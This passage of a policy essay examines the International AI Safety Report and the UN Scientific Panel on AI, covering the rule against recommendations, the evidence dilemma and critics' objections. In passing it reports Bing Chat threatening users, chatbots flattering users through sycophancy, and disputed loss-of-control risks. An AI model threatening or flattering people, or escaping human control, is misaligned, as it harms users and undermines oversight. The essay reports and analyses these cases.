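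Stephen Casper, one of the January report's writers, published a different criticism in the same month as Dobbe, about policy debates in general rather than the report. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments that insist on strong evidence before they regulate will systematically neglect certain risks.

They argue that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why Bing Chat, its AI search assistant, threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure, such as openly offensive statements about a group, and pay less attention to subtler bias in how a model describes people. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.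 The companies that may be regulated also produce much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

A government that waits for proof will therefore wait longest when companies stay silent, harm is hard to measure or nothing has gone wrong yet. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited this for years by calling for more research.

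The argument applies to any scientific assessment, because experts who review existing research inherit its gaps, however fairly they read it. The January report acknowledged this problem, describing an "information gap" between AI companies and everyone else. It also didn't require especially strong evidence to include a risk. It gave a full section to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, while reporting a broad consensus that the systems of the time could not cause it.

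Casper and colleagues base their proposed remedy on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, and might require them to register a large model or report accidents. A lack of evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules quickly, because the reports supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and public versions of safety documents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and Britain had adopted one.

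This is a good answer to the evidence dilemma because it describes a way to act early that imposes a fairly small burden and makes later decisions better informed. But they understate the downsides. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible" by comparing some extra paperwork with all the dangers from AI, when they should compare it with only the danger that registration would prevent. One of the fifteen measures, labels on AI-generated content, changes the product itself and is hard to describe as purely procedural. The January report's finding about watermarks on open models also counts against it. To the worry that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones, they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is convincing as long as policymakers interpret the information sensibly.

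Their main target was a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers asked that risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Seven of them also worked on the January report. People from both camps therefore contributed to it, which may be why the evidence dilemma reads a little like a compromise. The rule let the writers ask how policymakers might best get information about public safety, but Casper had to publish elsewhere to answer that governments should require companies to provide it.

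### What survives the replies

The simplest reply to the critics is that the writers state the report's limits openly, which answers the charge of concealment about benefits and mostly answers it about the technical focus. Another reply is that they report disagreement instead of settling it. On loss of control, they record that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely and others think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. This is a fair way to treat a disputed risk, but it doesn't help with risks the report leaves out, since readers can't see any disagreement about those.

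The Report's organisers also widened the review. The number of civil society organisations that commented rose from 19 for the January 2025 edition to 30 for the 2026 edition. Dobbe is listed among the 2026 edition's informal reviewers. Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with him on finding hazards in AI systems, became one of its four core writers, and Casper wrote for it again. This doesn't prove that anyone took their advice, but the organisers evidently included their critics.

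The strongest remaining criticism is that the writers never explained their choice of risks. They could have done so in a paragraph, as Bengio and colleagues did in 2026 when they gave reasons for a narrower selection and named topics they had dropped. The lopsided dilemma is harder to fix, because to say what is lost by acting too early, the writers would have to estimate the benefits that an unnecessary rule delays, and they have ruled benefits out of scope.

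## Whether reports without recommendations are useful, 2025 to 2026

Bengio's team prepared the January 2025 report for a summit of governments in Paris the following month. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told delegates there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. At the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier, his predecessor, Kamala Harris, had promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Bommasani (2025) compares the two speeches in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* to show how closely the summits follow national politics.

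Vance's speech is poor evidence about the Report because the American government had changed between the two summits, and the new one wanted something different from AI. Recommendations would hardly have persuaded Vance, and they might have given him specific proposals to reject.

### Citation and influence

A report influences a decision if the government would have decided differently without it, and official documents seldom record that. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke alongside Bengio at the India summit in February 2026 and, according to Digital Watch's transcript, described a law her government had introduced the year before. The law requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. The Report also covers such images, but that overlap is not evidence that it led to the law. Teo did not credit the Report with the law, and she said that policymakers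 care about the images because their constituents are upset.

The rule against recommendations makes the Report's influence harder to trace. Anyone can check whether a government adopted a recommendation, but a finding can influence a decision without being mentioned in it. Suppose an official reads the January 2025 report's finding on watermarks and then strikes a watermark clause from a draft bill. The Report would have changed the bill, but the bill's text wouldn't show it. Written evidence of influence would therefore be scarce whether or not the Report is useful.

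The UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) cites the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that existing tools for governing AI are fragmented. The citation is unsurprising, because Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Neither this case nor Singapore's shows a government choosing a policy because of the Report.

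### What the 2026 edition changed

Bengio's team published the second edition in February 2026 and kept the rule. The report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and the disclaimer now also covers the Expert Advisory Panel, which Bengio and colleagues say gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. This protects the governments that nominated the panel's members. China's nominee can comment on a chapter about open-weight models without anyone concluding that Beijing wants to restrict them. It also means that the nominating governments have not committed to anything.

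Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated an adviser. The United States did not, although it had agreed at Bletchley to support the work. Americans still take part as individuals. Nelson and several other American academics were senior advisers, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT wrote parts of the text, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reviewed it. Whatever the reasons for it, the US government's absence weakens the argument that a ban on recommendations keeps rival powers involved, although the ban may have helped to bring both countries in at first.

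The largest change was to the scope, which Bengio and colleagues narrowed to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They reasoned that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN Panel would cover the broader concerns. This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes the Report less useful to some policymakers. Teo warned at the India summit that if experts neglect what is most prominent in policymakers' minds, the conversation "may feel too theoretical" and lose momentum. The Report still covers the images she was worried about, but a minister worried about biased hiring software now has to look elsewhere.

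The writers also added scenarios and forecasts, using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. In the scenarios, progress by 2030 might slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. A minister can test a plan against all three. For example, a four-year programme to train safety inspectors would work well if progress slowed but would come too late if it accelerated. The IPCC's scenarios vary what governments do as well as the speed of technology, so the IPCC can say what staying below 2°C would require.

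The part on managing risks has moved furthest in the direction that critics such as Dobbe wanted. It is now about fifty pages long, and twelve of those cover technical safeguards. The rest covers institutional obstacles, the practices of companies and regulators, open-weight models, and "societal resilience", which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn voluntary practices into law.

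The report describes what companies and regulators do, but it does not compare what governments could do. For open-weight models, such a comparison might cover three policies: leaving developers alone, requiring tests before release, and forbidding the release of models above some level of capability. The experts would estimate how much misuse and how much useful research each policy would prevent, and say how confident they were. Bengio said in India that this step was missing. He would involve economists and social scientists, and would include doing nothing among the options.

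The rule doesn't forbid any of this. A bigger obstacle is the lack of evidence about policies. The UN Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Experts can't say much about what a policy would achieve if hardly anyone has measured what similar policies have done.

### Whose turn it is

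Bengio argues that the Report is useful because shared facts show who has to act next. In his interview with Transformer at the launch, he said that AI models' ability to help hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. He thought this gap "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He expected no treaties from the India summit but hoped it would help countries coordinate informally.

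Bengio's conclusion about policymakers is reasonable, but it depends on a view about who is responsible for public safety as well as on the evidence of a gap. Someone else could accept the same evidence and conclude that companies should slow down voluntarily, or that the benefits make the danger tolerable. Bengio was therefore right to offer his conclusion in an interview and not in the Report.

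Nelson defended the Report on more practical grounds, saying at the India summit that much of what people know about AI comes from journalism and that governments need something better than anecdotes. She hoped the Report would produce "stronger political spines" by giving officials evidence they could use to argue for difficult decisions. She also valued its coverage of risks that build on one another, such as job losses, manipulation and the loss of personal autonomy, which could together damage democracy even if none was catastrophic alone.

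Her defence is franker than the official one, because it describes a report that makes no recommendations but isn't neutral. She praised the writers for not telling governments what to do, but said that they end each section with "some nods to policy" and are good at "steering" readers towards the implications.

Nelson also said that "we all know what needs to be done". If so, the main obstacle is political will, and another review of the evidence can help only a little. Teo didn't seem to think so. She asked whether watermarking was the correct way to deal with harmful images, and whether labelling AI-generated content was even the right direction. She also warned that a badly aimed rule would give citizens a false promise of protection. The Report's finding on watermarks answers only a small part of her questions, and she would need the comparison of options for the rest.

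### Consensus at a conference

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and one of the 2026 edition's writers, thinks policymakers lack agreement among scientists. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. In his view, the Report is the best synthesis available and should remain a synthesis, because producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He finds "a complete void" when it comes to forming a consensus on AI policy, and he wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, to fill it.

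Bommasani's model is the IPCC without the government delegates. Researchers from many fields could be nominated, and would work in groups on the questions they know best. They would meet repeatedly, try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting, use fixed terms for uncertainty, and publish any dissent. They would aim to identify policies that are technically feasible and supported by research. Bommasani therefore does not object to the Report's rule, but wants a different group to identify these policies.

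Giving the job to NeurIPS raises two difficulties. AI researchers can establish whether a watermark survives editing, but they lack the expertise to judge what a licensing law would do to small companies. The conference also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry. Bommasani acknowledges this, and trusts that NeurIPS can manage it much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to somebody else. It is harder to find enough people without a conflict when the employers of much of the field have a stake in regulation.

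He also says the IPCC is credible partly because governments help choose its experts and scope. NeurIPS has nothing equivalent, but the UN does, and it was setting up its own body around the time he was writing.

### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN Panel, asks for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year, but does not ask the Panel's 40 members to be neutral. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They may not deal with military AI. The resolution asks them to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, so they have to cover the benefits that Bengio's team leaves out.

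It also sets up a separate meeting for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its findings. Governments divided climate work similarly in 1990, when they moved negotiations out of the IPCC. But the Dialogue is a much weaker forum, since it meets for at most two days a year and cannot regulate anything.

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a slight link through which governments could guide the panel's procedures, and a larger part in nominating its members. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The General Assembly appointed the members from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, but kept no power to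 approve what they write. The United Nations' *FAQ* adds that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

The members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July 2026. The evening before, the American government had let Anthropic restore two advanced models that it had forced the company to withdraw. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would make the work "very politicized", which would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that the report is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it leaves them out.

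A reporter from AFP then said that the climate panel, the IPCC, had explained the science thirty years ago, that this hadn't worked, and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that he and Ressa do the same outside their own panel, and that the Dialogue exists to discuss policy. He said that truth and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

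The example is weak support for the rule. The IPCC's delegates argue over summaries that already contain no recommendations, because governments have to approve every line. This is a good reason to keep governments out of the drafting, as the UN has done, but it has little bearing on whether scientists should give advice. The reporter's history is inconclusive too. Governments have done too little about climate change despite knowing many of their options, so it is far from clear that advice from the IPCC would have led them to do more.

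The panel also broke its own rule. In the section on human rights and democracy, its members write that the "most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture", by which they mean regulating the machinery of persuasion as well as what it produces. At the launch, Ressa called this the report's strongest "directional claim". It is a recommendation, because the panel names a policy, ranks it first and calls it required. If the panel had only assessed the options, it would have compared the likely effects of regulating design and policing content, and left the choice to governments.

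Elsewhere the members call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Calling it an option keeps the sentence within the rule. The claim would have been more convincing if the members had also described the platform's drawbacks, especially since the UN created their panel.

### Disagreement, evidence and the missing humans

A week after the launch, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) accused the panel of smoothing over disagreement. The panel's task is to document consensus and disagreement among scientists, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which points some members don't endorse. Ressa's remarks at the launch support this criticism. She called the report "the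 floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning the minimum that 40 people could agree on. A government preparing for serious but uncertain dangers also needs to know what the more worried members think and why the others disagree.

The panel does better in one place, its list of gaps in the evidence, where it explains that forecasts of AI's economic effects diverge because economists make different assumptions about how widely people will adopt AI and what new work it will create. A finance minister can learn from this to watch adoption and new kinds of work. The same kind of explanation would have improved the sections on loss of control and persuasion.

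Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns against developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. Their example is the panel's use of estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. Those estimates come from METR, which tests AI models but does not develop them, so the example is weaker than the general point. Developers still control much of what outsiders can measure. The panel could have marked which findings rest on a company's own tests so that readers could discount them.

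Tucker and colleagues' complaint about priorities repeats one that Dobbe made about the January 2025 report. The panel doesn't explain how it chose and ranked its topics, and they note that its emphasis on frontier AI matches the research interests of some prominent members. They ask for a published method, records of the deliberations, and public declarations of members' interests. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests, but doesn't require those disclosures to be public.

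Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI reflects a political choice. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio thinks the panel's members were trying to be neutral but ended up obscuring the role of AI companies. He objects to the statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Companies trained the chatbots on human ratings, which strengthened the habit, and then released them.

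He is right about the wording, and the rule does not justify it. Who built a system is a fact, and a report can state it without recommending a policy, just as the IPCC attributes global warming to human activity without recommending a carbon tax. But he goes too far when he calls such behaviour "engineered", since training often produces habits that developers did not intend. It would be more accurate to say that companies trained the chatbots in a way that made them sycophantic. He also concedes that the panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, and he wants it to apply that view throughout.

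The UN's *FAQ* answers one question that Tucker and colleagues raised, whether governments can filter the panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel's funding is less clear. It names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation into the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that any finding is wrong, but they make it harder for the panel to argue that it should be trusted because it recommends nothing, since a donor could also benefit from the choice of topics and evidence.

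Bengio said in India that he would keep supporting independent assessments of this kind. The UN Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly may decide later that year whether to continue the panel's mandate. In the meantime, its members plan shorter briefs on single subjects. One proposed subject is how well existing instruments for governing AI work, and an assessment of policy options would need evidence on this.
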